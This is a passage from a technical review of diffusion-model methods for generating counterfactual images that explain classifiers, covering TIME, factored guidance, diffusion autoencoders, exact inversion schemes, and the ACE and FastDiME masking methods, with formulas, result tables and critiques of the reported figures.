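TIME replaces the empty prompt with the prompt for the original class. During denoising, the target class has weight 1+w and the original class has weight −w. Inversion swaps these weights. For smiling, TIME first tries (τ, w) = (25, 3), then (30, 4), (35, 4) and (35, 6). For age, it starts at (30, 4).

### Flip rates and ablations

On CelebA-HQ test images, TIME flipped 97.1 per cent of smile predictions and 89.9 per cent of age predictions. Jeanneret and colleagues varied depth and guidance weight for the smile task on 1,000 validation images. Each cell below gives the flip rate and face similarity (FS).

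| Inversion depth τ | w = 3 | w = 4 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30.1%, 0.896 | 41.0%, 0.857 | 50.1%, 0.823 |
| 30 | 62.1%, 0.815 | 74.0%, 0.771 | 80.8%, 0.730 |
| 35 | 87.1%, 0.723 | 92.9%, 0.673 | 95.0%, 0.631 |

Noise depth matters as much for TIME as for DiME, even though TIME's noise encodes the image. Increasing the steps from 25 to 35 at w = 3 nearly tripled the flip rate but lowered FS from 0.896 to 0.723. The weakest setting flipped fewer than a third of the images, so most of the counterfactuals in the main experiment probably came from later attempts.

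When an attempt fails, the paper advises users to strengthen the guidance before increasing the depth, but its results seem to support increasing the depth first. The setting (30, 3) flipped 12 percentage points more images than (25, 5) with almost the same FS, and (35, 3) had a similar advantage over (30, 5). However, stronger guidance adds no computing time.

Three further ablations used τ = 35 and w = 4. With these settings, the complete method flipped 92.9 per cent of the images with an FS of 0.673. Replacing the learned context word with a generic description lowered the flip rate to 73.9 per cent and raised FS to 0.748. Ordinary classifier-free guidance with the empty prompt gave a flip rate of 75.9 per cent and an FS of 0.775. Learning one vector per word instead of three gave a flip rate of 88.1 per cent and an FS of 0.718.

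Ordinary guidance gives almost the same result as the complete method at τ = 30, which flipped 74.0 per cent with an FS of 0.771. Pushing away from the original class therefore seems to act mainly as stronger guidance. It reaches a given flip rate with fewer steps, but the edits are no closer to the original.

TIME did worst on street scenes. Jeanneret and colleagues applied it to a classifier that decides whether a car should stop or go forward, using dashboard photographs from the BDD100k dataset. TIME flipped 81.8 per cent of the decisions but altered most of the picture, with an S³ of only 0.77. Some edits were still informative. For instance, removing red lights and adding motion blur changed "stop" to "forward".

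### Why a good reconstruction can still give a large edit

TIME's inverter reproduces its input, yet the age edits preserved identity poorly, with a face verification accuracy (FVA) of only 79.3 per cent against 96.6 per cent for smiling. Exact inversion guarantees recovery of the original image only if denoising repeats the predictions made during inversion, and a counterfactual requires different predictions.

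The DDIM formula shows how the differences add up. Let r_t = √((1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) be the ratio of the noise weight to the image weight at step t. Suppose that the inversion is exact, that the predictions e_t lead from z_τ back to the original x, and that the altered predictions e′_t lead from the same z_τ to x′. Dividing each DDIM step by √ᾱ_{t−1} and adding up the steps gives

x′ − x = − Σ (r_t − r_{t−1}) (e′_t − e_t), summed from t = 1 to τ

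The edit is a weighted sum of the changes in predicted noise, and the weights r_t − r_{t−1} add up to r_τ. This total is nine times as large at ᾱ_τ = 0.1 as at 0.9, so the same change in the predictions moves the image nine times as far. The inverter's accuracy doesn't appear in the sum. After the first altered step, the two runs have different noisy states, so their predictions for the hair and background may differ even if the new prompt concerns only the mouth.

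Guidance enlarges the differences. In TIME, at any given noisy state, the guided predictions for denoising and for inversion differ by

(1+2w) [ ε_θ(z_t, t, C_target) − ε_θ(z_t, t, C_original) ]

because the two prompts exchange their weights 1+w and −w. At w = 4 the factor is 9. Ordinary guidance in both directions would give 1+w, or 5, which fits the ablation in which TIME's version behaved like a stronger push.

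Many other methods apply guidance only during denoising. Their predictions then differ from those made during inversion, so the image drifts even when the prompt stays the same. A reconstruction test without guidance does not detect this drift.

Recovered noise can also be inaccurate even when it reconstructs the image well. In their DDIM study, Zeng and colleagues inverted generated images, so they knew the true starting noise. For faces, fixed-point iteration reconstructed the images almost perfectly, but its noise was slightly farther from the true noise than that of plain DDIM inversion (mean squared errors of 0.88 and 0.80, where unrelated noise would score 2), and the outline of the head remained visible in it. Images generated from points halfway between the true and the recovered noise were often corrupted. On bedrooms and churches, fixed-point iteration recovered the noise more accurately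 than plain inversion. The interpolation test doesn't edit an image, but it suggests that noise that reproduces an image perfectly can give poor results once something alters the path.

### Guiding only the targeted attribute

Classifier-free guidance has another side effect when the prompt describes several attributes. If the prompt is "smiling, female, old" and only the smile is new, the guidance weight exaggerates the whole description, so the face may also look older or more feminine. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues call this attribute amplification in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026, first appeared in 2025).

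They studied it in causal counterfactuals, where the edit targets a labelled attribute. Their diffusion models take a list of attributes instead of a text prompt. Plain DDIM inversion under the original attributes recovers the noise, and guided denoising under the new attributes produces the edit. They used 1,000 steps because shorter runs preserved identity less well.

Their remedy divides the attributes into groups and gives each group m its own weight ω_m:

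ε_factored = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + Σ ω_m [ ε_θ(z_t, t, c_m) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) ]

Here c_m contains the attributes of group m and leaves the others blank. With a single group, the formula reduces to ordinary guidance with ω = 1+w. Xia and colleagues mostly used two groups, one for the targeted attribute and any attributes it causally affects, and one for the attributes that should stay the same. The derivation assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy image, so closely entangled attributes belong in the same group. With two groups, each denoising step needs three network evaluations instead of two.

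The CelebA-HQ test used faces at 64 by 64 pixels and a model with three attributes: smiling, male and young. The edit targeted only smiling. A separate classifier then scored how clearly the edited faces showed each attribute. The scores below are AUROC values, where 50 is chance and 100 means the classifier perfectly separates faces with and without the attribute. The last column gives the mean absolute error after a second edit back to the original attributes.

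| Guidance weights | Smiling | Male | Young | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ω = 1) | 86.5 | 96.9 | 78.6 | 0.113 |
| Single weight, ω = 3 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 90.3 | 0.263 |
| Factored, 3 for smiling and 1.2 for the rest | 99.6 | 95.4 | 77.6 | 0.177 |

With a single weight, the score for age rose almost as much as the score for smiling, so faces looked more distinctly young or old. Factored guidance made the smile slightly clearer than a single weight did and left age almost unchanged. It also reduced the error in recovering the original image from the counterfactual, although this error remained well above the level without guidance. The error is measured after making the edit and reversing it, so it doesn't directly measure how far the counterfactual is from the original.

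Chest X-rays showed the same effect. When Xia and colleagues changed the patient's recorded sex, a single guidance weight of 3 raised the scores of the untargeted attributes by 10.7 points on average, more than the 7.5 points for sex. Factored guidance raised the untargeted scores by 0.6 points and sex by 7.6.

The protection is incomplete and can overshoot. When the edit targeted age with the same weights of 3 and 1.2, the score for male fell from 95.7 to 90.0, so the edited faces showed their sex less clearly. Xia and colleagues count lower off-target scores as better, so such a loss counts as an improvement. A higher weight on the untargeted group counteracts this loss but weakens the intended change. With a weight of 2.5 on age, raising the other weight from 1.2 to 1.5 turned a 3.8-point loss for male into a 0.7-point gain but reduced the gain for age from 19.5 to 16.2 points.

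Factored guidance also requires someone to label the attributes and decide in advance which ones should stay fixed. If the model's attribute list omits hair or background, the method has no separate weight for them. When the goal is to explain a classifier, there is a further risk that the protected group includes the shortcut the classifier uses.

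## Diffusion autoencoders: exact inversion

In TIME, the noise holds nearly everything about a picture, because the prompt records only the general look of the dataset and the image's class. A diffusion autoencoder divides the content more evenly between the noise and a semantic code. An encoder network Φ compresses the image x into this code, h = Φ(x), a list of several hundred numbers that describes what the picture shows. The diffusion model receives h at every step, so its noise prediction becomes ε_θ(z_t, t, h). Inverting the image under h gives a noise code that holds what h leaves out, such as the exact pose, layout and texture. Decoding the two codes together returns the original image. To make a counterfactual, one changes h and keeps the noise code.

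Preechakul and colleagues introduced diffusion autoencoders in 2022, training the encoder and the diffusion decoder together. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) kept an existing encoder frozen and trained only the decoder, a method they call DiDAE. For faces they used CLIP, a network already trained to match photographs with captions. Bender, Kunz and colleagues published an extended version, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, in October 2026.

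### One counterfactual from start to finish

Both papers test DiDAE on classifiers with a planted shortcut. The CelebA classifier, for example, should recognise blond hair, but in 98 per cent of its training photographs the person's sex also predicted the label. The October version edits a face as follows:

1. Compute the semantic code h, and invert the image under h to obtain the noise code.
2. Write h as the average code plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, h = h̄ + Σ c_k v_k. Labelled photographs supply one direction for blond hair and one for sex.
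3. Pick a direction v_k. A linear score g·h, which imitates the classifier, shows which way to move, since changing c_k by δ changes the score by δ(g·v_k).
4. Move c_k to the highest or lowest value that occurs among a set of validation images.
5. Decode the edited semantic code together with the unchanged noise code.
6. Check the classifier's prediction.

In step 4, the January version instead used the distance δ = −2(g·h)/(g·v_k), which exactly reverses the sign of the score. This goes wrong when a direction barely affects the score. If g·h is 1, the move is −4 for a direction with g·v_k = 0.5 but −40 for one with g·v_k = 0.05, which may be far outside the decoder's training data. Keeping c_k within the observed range prevents such jumps, although the edit may then be too small to flip the prediction.

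Each image needs to be inverted only once for all directions, and no step requires a gradient. On one A100 GPU, Bender and colleagues produced about 14 CelebA counterfactuals per second, compared with 0.02 for DiME.

Their main measure of quality is Gain, which shows how much the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. A "teacher", usually another classifier trained without the shortcut, picks out edits that flipped the prediction although the true class stayed the same. These images go back into the training set with their original label, and the classifier trains further. With A as the accuracy averaged over all combinations of label and shortcut,

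Gain = 100 (A_after − A_before) / (1 − A_before)

On the hair task, Bender and Morik reported a Gain of 20.4 for DiDAE, compared with 18.3 for DiME, 19.9 for ACE and 23.4 for SCE, a slow gradient-based method. But the accuracies they give elsewhere, 74.3 per cent before and 78.3 after, imply a Gain of only 15.6. DFR, which retrains only the classifier's last layer and uses no counterfactuals, reached 77.5 per cent accuracy. DiDAE did much better on Square, a synthetic dataset in which the classifier should judge the brightness of a small square and the background brightness is the shortcut. Its Gain there was 82.6, compared with 88.8 for SCE and zero for DiME and ACE.

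On faces, SCE also changed the prediction of both the classifier and an independently trained copy far more often than DiDAE did, in 92.0 per cent of cases compared with 42.0 per cent. Bender and Morik suspected that the gap came from oversized moves in step 4 and from the detail that DDIM inversion loses.

### Inversions that can be undone

DDIM inversion is inexact because inverting a step exactly would require the noise prediction at a state the inversion hasn't reached yet. Exact schemes arrange the computation so that every prediction they need is available in both directions.

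EDICT, the inverter used in TIME, does this with two copies of the noisy image, z and y. Write a DDIM step as z_{t−1} = A_t z_t + B_t ε_θ(z_t, t). EDICT predicts the noise for each copy from the other one:

z* = A_t z_t + B_t ε_θ(y_t, t)

y* = A_t y_t + B_t ε_θ(z*, t)

The reverse step starts with z* and y*. The second equation then has only one unknown, y_t, and solving for it leaves z_t as the only unknown in the first. EDICT also averages the copies slightly after each step to stop them drifting apart. This averaging is reversible too, but reversing it enlarges any gap between the copies, including gaps from rounding errors. Each step takes two network evaluations instead of one, and exact reconstruction requires storing both final copies.

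BELM, a multistep sampler from 2024, links three neighbouring states. In its simplest form,

z_{t−1} = m₁ z_{t+1} + m₂ z_t + m₃ ε_θ(z_t, t)

where the noise schedule fixes the constants m at each step. The network sees only the middle state, so one can solve the equation for z_{t+1} as easily as for z_{t−1}. This needs a single evaluation per step, but inversion requires a second state to get started, and the noise code consists of two neighbouring states.

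Edit-friendly DDPM inversion, which Bender and colleagues used for nearly all their results, keeps the random sampler and records its noise. It first makes a separately noised copy z_t of the original for every step. Then it computes the noise that the sampler would have needed to get from each copy to the next:

n_t = ( z_{t−1} − μ_t(z_t, h) ) / σ_t

where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the denoising step. Replaying z_{t−1} = μ_t(z_t, h) + σ_t n_t retraces the same states and ends at the original image, apart from rounding. Storage is the main cost. With 20 steps, the starting state and the noise maps contain 21 times as many numbers as the image.

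This reconstruction would succeed even with a useless network, because n_t stores whatever the prediction missed. A perfect reconstruction is therefore no evidence that the decoder can edit the image well. Once h changes to h′, the edited states differ from the recorded ones by a gap d_t, which starts at zero and develops as

d_{t−1} = μ_t(z_t + d_t, h′) − μ_t(z_t, h)

The stored noise has cancelled out, so only the decoder's response to the new code determines where the gap appears. Nothing in the formula keeps the gap out of the background. The same holds for BELM and for EDICT, as TIME's large edits showed.

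### DDIM against edit-friendly DDPM

Bender and colleagues compared the two inversions with the same directions, classifier and number of counterfactuals. Both used 20 steps. Apart from the flip rate, counted per attempt, and Gain, the measures are as follows:

- Diversity compares two attempts on the same image. It is one minus the cosine similarity of their changes, so a score of 100 means that they changed unrelated features.
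- Sparsity is 100 if an edit changes only one of the two features (hair or sex on CelebA) and 0 if it changes both equally.
- The non-adversarial rate (NA) is the share of flips that also flip an independently trained copy of the classifier.
- Unbiasedness is 100 if edits mainly change the classifier's dominant feature as often as the classifier follows that feature when the two conflict.
- Speed is the number of counterfactuals per second.

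| Data and inversion | Flip rate | Diversity | Sparsity | NA | Unbiasedness | Speed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, DDIM | 44.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 75.0 | 87.1 | 17.3 | 21.3 |
| CelebA, DDPM | 53.0 | 75.8 | 61.2 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 14.2 | 32.7 |
| Square, DDIM | 55.2 | 79.2 | 71.9 | 90.3 | 84.6 | 47.8 | 88.6 |
| Square, DDPM | 50.5 | 83.0 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 92.8 | 60.3 | 79.2 |

On CelebA, DDPM inversion scores better than DDIM in five of the seven columns. On Square it scores better in four, but DDIM's Gain is 9.4 points higher. Each row comes from a single random seed. Over four seeds, the Gain of the DDPM version had a standard deviation of 2.2 on Square and 2.3 on CelebA, so if DDIM varies about as much, the seed alone probably doesn't explain either difference in Gain. The speeds on Square are less reliable, with a standard deviation of 11.1.

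None of the columns measures closeness to the original image. Bender and colleagues deliberately left out pixel distance, LPIPS and face similarity, arguing that these metrics give better scores to edits that spread many faint changes over the picture. The experiment therefore can't show which inversion preserves more of the original.

They explain the split by noting that Square images are small, at 64 by 64 pixels, and that the square and the background occupy separate areas, so DDIM's error does little harm. Hair colour and sex affect much more of a face, and edits to them benefit from exact reconstruction. This may explain why DDIM doesn't lose on Square, but not why it won by 9.4 points, since a harmless error should produce a tie.

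The number of convincing flips fits the results better. Multiplying the flip rate by NA gives a rough yield per attempt of 50 per cent for DDIM and 40 per cent for DDPM on Square, but 33 and 45 per cent on CelebA. On both datasets, the method with the higher yield also has the higher Gain. DDIM's smoothing may help on Square by removing fine patterns that fool only one network, since the images have almost no detail to lose. Yield doesn't fully explain Gain, though, because another decoder on CelebA had a yield of 41 per cent and a Gain of only 18.3.

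The two inversions differ in randomness as well as exactness, since DDIM is deterministic and the DDPM version replays random draws. Running EDICT or BELM on the same task, or DDIM with many more steps, would separate the effects of these two differences.

The table supports part of what Bender and Morik suspected in January. With DDIM inversion, the October version's new rule for step 4 gave a Gain of 21.3 on CelebA, barely above the January version's 20.4. Switching to DDPM inversion raised it to 32.7. The lossy inversion therefore seems to have been the larger problem on faces, although the two versions also differ in other details.

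### Inversion as causal abduction

The split between the two codes resembles an older account of counterfactuals in causal inference. A structural causal model describes an outcome as X = F(P, U), where P is the known causes and U is all the unobserved factors that make this case different from others with the same P. Judea Pearl's procedure answers "what if P had been different?" in three steps: abduction infers U from the observed case, action replaces P with a new value α, and prediction recomputes the outcome with the old U. In a diffusion autoencoder, inversion corresponds to abduction, changing h to action, and decoding to prediction.

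On this reading, an inaccurate inversion gets the individual case wrong before the edit begins. Wu, Wang and Li (2025), in *The Causal Round Trip*, turned the argument into a bound. Let T be the encoder that infers the noise code and H the decoder. X_α is the true counterfactual, X̂_α is the model's version, and L limits how strongly the decoder can amplify a difference between noise codes. Then

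E‖X̂_α − X_α‖² ≤ 2 E‖H(T(X_α, α), α) − X_α‖² + 2L² E‖T(X, P) − T(X_α, α)‖²

The first term on the right is the reconstruction error, which exact inversion removes. The second compares the noise codes of the original and its true counterfactual. These codes should be identical because only P differs between the two cases. The proof inserts the reconstruction of X_α between X̂_α and X_α and applies the triangle inequality.

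Wu and colleagues also prove that counterfactuals are exact if the round trip is lossless, the true mechanism allows U to be recovered, and the noise code is statistically independent of P. Exact inversion satisfies only the first condition. To bound the second term of the inequality by the training error, they assume that an ideal encoder already gives an observation and its counterfactual the same code.

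The paper's proof that BELM removes the first term has a gap. It assumes that encoding and decoding use the same sequence of noise predictions, but under that assumption DDIM would be exact too. The paper's decoding formula needs the prediction at z_t to compute z_{t−1}, but encoding runs in the other direction, so z_t isn't available yet. The paper leaves the justification to the earlier work on BELM. The three-state form given above avoids the problem with z_t.

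The experiments use tabular data, and the paper leaves images to future work. In one test on synthetic data with a true average effect of 202.29, the full method had an error of 12.14. Replacing BELM with DDIM raised the error to 17.68, and removing an extra training loss for predicting the outcome raised it to 64.53. In another test, with partly simulated earnings, the error in individual effects was 1,072 with BELM and 2,086 with DDIM. A normalising flow, a type of network that is exactly invertible by design, had an error of 442,230, so exact inversion doesn't guarantee good counterfactuals.

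Wu and colleagues' score for how well each method recovered U also raises doubts about BELM. The score is exp(−(δ_U + δ_SRE)), where δ_U is the squared error in the recovered noise relative to the noise's own size, and δ_SRE is the reconstruction error, which they set to zero for BELM. BELM scored 0.3679, or e⁻¹, in all five runs, so δ_U must be 1, the value you would get by guessing the average noise for everybody. The model estimated effects better than its competitors in that test, but the score is no evidence that it recovered the individual factors.

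### Class information in the noise code

The second term of the bound reflects a problem with keeping the noise code fixed. If that code also records the original hair colour, decoding will shift the edited hair back towards that colour. In the extreme case, the noise code contains the whole image and the decoder ignores h, so reconstruction is perfect but changing h has no effect.

A one-number example covers the cases in between. It is an illustration and doesn't come from the papers. Let each class have a mean m, either −1 or +1, around which x varies with standard deviation s. Suppose that the decoder has learned only a fraction λ of the class difference, so it turns a code u into x = λm + su. Exact inversion gives

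u = (x − λm)/s = [ (x − m) + (1−λ)m ] / s

The term (1−λ)m is what remains of the original class. Decoding under the other class moves x by 2λ instead of 2, so at λ = 0.5 the edit is half as large as it should be. The reconstruction is still exact for every λ.

Two observations suggest that real decoders behave this way to some extent. TIME needed stronger guidance after exact inversion made many images hard to edit. Bender and colleagues say that with their natural-image decoder, a fully inverted state is nearly sufficient on its own, so the change to h has little effect on decoding. They therefore strengthen the semantic code's effect with a guidance weight of 2. They also suggest using fresh noise or a lower inversion strength, which would reduce fidelity somewhat, but they don't report testing either. TIME's results suggest the opposite about strength, since deeper inversion flipped more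 predictions.

Bender and colleagues tested this decoder with a classifier trained to separate fireboats from lifeboats, with water jets planted as a shortcut. For 444 images, the linear score predicted that changing the water-jet component would flip the label. After decoding, 109 of these images flipped the real classifier's label, and in 92 of those the water-jet component had moved in the intended direction. These losses could occur because the noise code counteracts the edit or because the linear score approximates the classifier poorly.

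Other results don't fit the objection. In a classifier for railway cars, edits to a "tracks" component often rearranged the whole scene, so the noise code retained too little. On CelebA, the more faithful DDPM inversion flipped more predictions than DDIM. Bender and colleagues examined 16 randomly chosen faces and concluded that failed flips rarely came from failed edits. The hair colour usually changed as intended, but the classifier also relied on sex, which still favoured the original class.

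The decoder's training can also limit how accurately it makes edits. In *Cycle Diffusion Model for Counterfactual Image Generation*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited brain scans to show a different age. A separate network's age estimates for the edited scans differed from the target age by 9.71 years on average, compared with an error of 2.23 years on real scans. Huang and colleagues then trained the diffusion model further, penalizing it when a scan edited to another age and back differed from the original. This reduced the error on edited scans to 7.87 years.

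A more direct test of the noise code would re-encode each finished counterfactual and measure what fraction of the requested change was achieved, which corresponds to λ in the example. DiDAE's ranking procedure already re-encodes the counterfactuals, but it checks only whether the component moved in the right direction.

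## ACE and FastDiME: masks taken from a first edit

A mask can stop an edit from spreading into the background, which exact inversion doesn't do. The mask is hard to choose because nobody knows in advance which pixels have to change to flip the prediction. ACE and FastDiME both take the mask from an edit that is in progress or already made. They find the pixels where the edited image differs most from the original, let those change, and restore the rest.

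### ACE: an adversarial attack through a filter

Jeanneret and colleagues obtain ACE's first edit from an adversarial attack, but they place a diffusion model between the image and the classifier f. This filter, F_τ, adds noise to the image up to a small depth τ and denoises it again. The attack minimises

L(f(F_τ(x′)), y′) + λ_d d(x′, x)

Faint adversarial noise no longer helps to lower the loss, because the filter removes most of it before the image reaches the classifier. The edits that survive denoising tend to be visible changes in shape and colour. The distance d is either ℓ1, which favours small, concentrated edits, or ℓ2, which gives broader ones.

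The attack runs for 50 updates, each of which moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. The filter has to be short because each update backpropagates through all its denoising steps. On CelebA, ACE uses DiME's diffusion model with only 5 of 50 steps. If that model follows the noise schedule assumed for DiME above, ᾱ is about 0.90 at this depth, compared with 0.40 for DiME, and the limit on the expected squared change in one unguided pass falls from 1.2 to 0.2. Jeanneret and colleagues chose the depth so that the filtered original looked like the original and kept its label, but they give no results for other depths.

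The attack produces what the paper calls a pre-explanation. ACE turns it into a mask in four steps:

1. For each pixel, add up the absolute differences from the original over the colour channels.
2. Divide by the largest value in the image.
3. Dilate the result, which means giving each pixel the largest value within a 15-by-15 square around it.
4. Keep the pixels above a threshold, 0.15 on CelebA.

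Dilation enlarges the mask, so one isolated pixel above the threshold adds a block of 225 pixels, or 1.4 per cent of a 128-by-128 image. The threshold is a fraction of the largest change, so the size of change it excludes varies between images. At a threshold of 0.15, the mask leaves out isolated changes below 30 brightness levels if the largest change is 200, but includes changes just above 3 if the largest is 20. One strong artefact can therefore keep weaker changes that mattered to the classifier out of the mask. The thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.15 across datasets and tasks. Jeanneret and colleagues tuned them on each dataset but published no scores for the alternatives.

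### RePaint: blending the edit with the original

Pasting the original pixels around the edit would leave visible edges wherever the two images differ. ACE instead blends them during another round of denoising, using a method from *RePaint* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022). The method fills in missing parts of an image using an ordinary diffusion model that wasn't trained for this task.

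Let the mask M be 1 where the picture may change and 0 elsewhere, and let ⊙ stand for multiplication pixel by pixel. One step of RePaint is

z_{t−1} = M ⊙ z^new_{t−1} + (1−M) ⊙ z^orig_{t−1}

where z^new_{t−1} is the sampler's usual draw from N(μ(z_t), Σ(z_t)), and z^orig_{t−1} is a freshly noised copy of the original:

z^orig_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} x + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}) ε

The two parts need the same noise level because the network learned from images with the same noise level throughout. (The RePaint paper prints ᾱ_t in the second formula. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), which uses RePaint to fill in dead regions of a particle detector, gives the matching index.) SDEdit's masked version makes the same replacement.

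Used alone, this step tends to produce content that has the right texture but doesn't fit the picture. In one of Lugmayr and colleagues' examples, the model fills a gap in a picture of a dog with fur that matches the coat but makes no sense as part of the animal. At every step, the network adjusts the two regions to make them fit together, but the next replacement discards its changes outside the mask and inserts a copy of the original that doesn't reflect the new content. Later steps make smaller changes, so they can't correct a bad match, and a seam remains. The coarse layout also forms early, when noise almost hides the surroundings.

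RePaint's remedy is resampling. After a denoising step, it adds noise again,

z_t = √(1−β_t) z_{t−1} + √β_t ε

and repeats the step. The new z_t retains some of the content that the network has just fitted to its surroundings, so the next attempt starts from a better match. Lugmayr and colleagues tested this on 32 ImageNet photographs. Resampling four times lowered the LPIPS distance from the true picture from 0.168 to 0.134, whereas spending the same computation on finer denoising steps gave 0.161. Their final version goes back ten steps at a time and repeats each stretch ten times.

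Some error may still remain. Rout, Parulekar and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Theoretical Justification for Image Inpainting using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that, for a linear model, a misalignment in RePaint's reverse steps hinders recovery of the true image. They also proposed a corrected version that provably recovers it.

ACE uses the replacement step without resampling, and starts from the noised pre-explanation at depth τ instead of from pure noise. Resampling is probably unnecessary because the pre-explanation already fits its surroundings, and the pre-explanation and surroundings both remain clearly visible at ᾱ ≈ 0.90. The paper describes the finished counterfactual as identical to the original outside the mask, but its printed algorithm ends with a denoising step, so exact identity would require copying the original pixels into that region once more.

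### What the refinement changes

Jeanneret and colleagues compared ACE on CelebA with three versions that have no mask: the pre-explanation itself, a copy of it filtered with the 5 coarse steps used in the attack, and a copy filtered without skipping any of the model's steps.

| Version | sFID, smile | MNAC, smile | Flip rate, smile | sFID, age | MNAC, age | Flip rate, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
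| Pre-explanation | 4.63 | 3.48 | 99.82% | 6.71 | 3.76 | 99.55% |
| Filtered, coarse steps | 10.30 | 3.43 | 99.97% | 9.09 | 3.13 | 99.77% |
| Filtered, all steps | 4.61 | 3.16 | 93.37% | 6.20 | 3.53 | 93.50% |
| Filtered with mask (ACE) | 3.97 | 2.94 | 99.86% | 4.62 | 2.94 | 99.35% |

The mask clearly improves realism, because coarse filtering degrades the whole picture and the mask confines the damage to the edited region. It also reduces the number of changed attributes. The evidence that it keeps the image closer to the original is weaker, because face similarity was about 0.87 for all four versions. On the smile task of CelebA-HQ, the pre-explanation scored slightly higher than the finished counterfactual (0.92 against 0.89). The pre-explanation stays close because the diffusion model hasn't yet redrawn it, but it contains visible artefacts.

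Filtering with all the steps lowered the flip rate by more than 6 percentage points. Jeanneret and colleagues expected this, since the attack had optimised the edits for the coarse filter. The drop also means that some edits flip the prediction only with the coarse filter, which makes them less convincing as changes in meaning.

ACE worked less well on classes that differ in more than a small region. When converting between zebras and sorrel horses in ImageNet photographs, it flipped the classifier's decision in 47 per cent of cases with the ℓ1 distance and 81 per cent with ℓ2. A shallow filter probably restricts the edits too much for such changes.

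### FastDiME: computing the mask during denoising

ACE's blending stage has no guidance, so nothing corrects the prediction if it changes back. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with FastDiME, which computes the mask during the guided edit.

For faces, FastDiME keeps DiME's noise depth and loss weights. It replaces the complete denoising run in each round with the one-step clean-image estimate x̂(z_t), which reduces calls to the diffusion model from 1,830 to about 60 per pass. It also approximates the gradient at z_t with the gradient at x̂, which avoids backpropagating through the diffusion network.

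In the second half of the run, each round includes three additional operations:

1. Compute a mask M_t from the difference between x̂(z_t) and the original x, using normalisation, a threshold of 0.15 and a dilation of 5 pixels.
2. Replace z_t outside the mask with a copy of the original, noised to level t.
3. Replace x̂ outside the mask with the original itself.

The third operation protects the flip to the target class by applying the classifier after the pixels have been restored. If restoring them has lowered the classifier's score for that class, the next gradient can strengthen the edit inside the mask.

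Masking starts only at the halfway point because the early clean-image estimates are blurry. A blurred face differs from the original along every edge, so an early mask would include many pixels that the edit hadn't meaningfully changed.

The two-pass versions can use a mask from the beginning of the second pass, which protects the restored pixels even in the noisiest steps. FastDiME-2 completes an edit without a mask, computes a mask from the result, and then runs the guided edit again with this mask fixed throughout. FastDiME-2+ does the same, except that its first pass is a complete FastDiME run with the changing mask.

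Weng and colleagues compared these methods on CelebA. The table gives face similarity (FS), flip rates, and the total time for 1,000 smile edits on one 16-gigabyte GPU. Its FS values for DiME and ACE come from the ACE paper.

| Method | FS, smile | Flip rate, smile | FS, age | Flip rate, age | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0.729 | 97.2% | 0.671 | 99.0% | 730 |
| ACE, ℓ1 | 0.874 | 97.6% | 0.782 | 96.2% | 138 |
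| ACE, ℓ2 | 0.867 | 84.3% | 0.797 | 77.5% | 139 |
| FastDiME | 0.758 | 99.0% | 0.738 | 98.6% | 46 |
| FastDiME-2 | 0.773 | 99.4% | 0.750 | 99.3% | 78 |
| FastDiME-2+ | 0.785 | 98.9% | 0.766 | 98.7% | 91 |

All three FastDiME versions preserve the face better than DiME, but not as well as ACE. ACE starts from a much shallower noise depth, and it also changes the classifier's confidence less. On smiles, ACE's ℓ1 version changed it by 0.72 on average, compared with 0.82 for FastDiME. ACE's images may therefore stay closer to the originals partly because they stop nearer the decision boundary.

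The two papers report different flip rates for ACE. Jeanneret and colleagues' ablation gives 99.35 per cent for age, in a row whose other scores match the ℓ2 version, while Weng and colleagues measured 77.5 per cent for that version. Neither paper explains the gap. ACE's ℓ2 edits stay close to the original image, but they may fail to change the classifier's decision much more often than the original evaluation suggests.

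FastDiME's advertised 20-fold speed-up over DiME is for the version without a mask, which took 36 minutes. With the mask, FastDiME was about 16 times as fast as DiME, and FastDiME-2+ was about 8 times as fast. FastDiME needed about an eighth of ACE's memory. Its approximate gradient didn't seem to reduce the flip rate. In a separate test with a mask, FastDiME flipped 99.7 per cent of smiles. GMD, a related method that, unlike FastDiME, backpropagates through the diffusion network, flipped 88.1 per cent with the same mask settings.

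### How large the mask should be

In an ablation on 4,000 CelebA images, a mask improved closeness to the original only if it was tight. Without a mask, FastDiME had a face similarity of 0.73 for smiling and 0.70 for age. FastDiME-2 with a 5-pixel dilation raised these to 0.77 and 0.75. With ACE's 15-pixel dilation, they were the same as without a mask. The flip rate hardly changed with the mask, staying between 99.5 and 99.8 per cent for FastDiME-2.

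Mask settings had a similar effect on chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels, where the edit was meant to remove a pacemaker. FastDiME's average L1 distance was 0.108 without a mask and 0.090 with the default dilation of 21 pixels. It fell to 0.048 with a dilation of 5, and to 0.036 with the default dilation and a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.15. An edit that leaves the pacemaker in place also gets a low L1 distance, so a low value alone doesn't show that the edit worked.

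The other medical tests suggest that the mask weakens some edits. For removing chest drains from X-rays, L1 fell from 0.075 with DiME to 0.055 with FastDiME, but the average change in the guiding classifier's confidence also fell, from 0.25 to 0.22. For rulers in photographs of skin lesions, L1 fell from 0.078 to 0.063 and the confidence change from 0.52 to 0.37. The two test sets had only 164 and 173 images.

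Weng and colleagues remove such objects to test whether a separate diagnostic classifier uses them as shortcuts. If its confidence changes when the drain disappears, it probably relied on the drain, provided the edit changed nothing else important. This condition matters in one of their face experiments, where they treated the smile as a possible shortcut for age and trained classifiers on data with different correlations between the two. Flipping the smile changed confidence by 0.32 on average for the classifier trained on data where everyone in one age class smiled, and by 0.14 for the one trained on data where smiles were equally common in both classes. The second classifier had no obvious reason to use the smile as a shortcut, so part of the 0.14 may come from other changes to the face.

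### Filtering the guidance instead of the pixels

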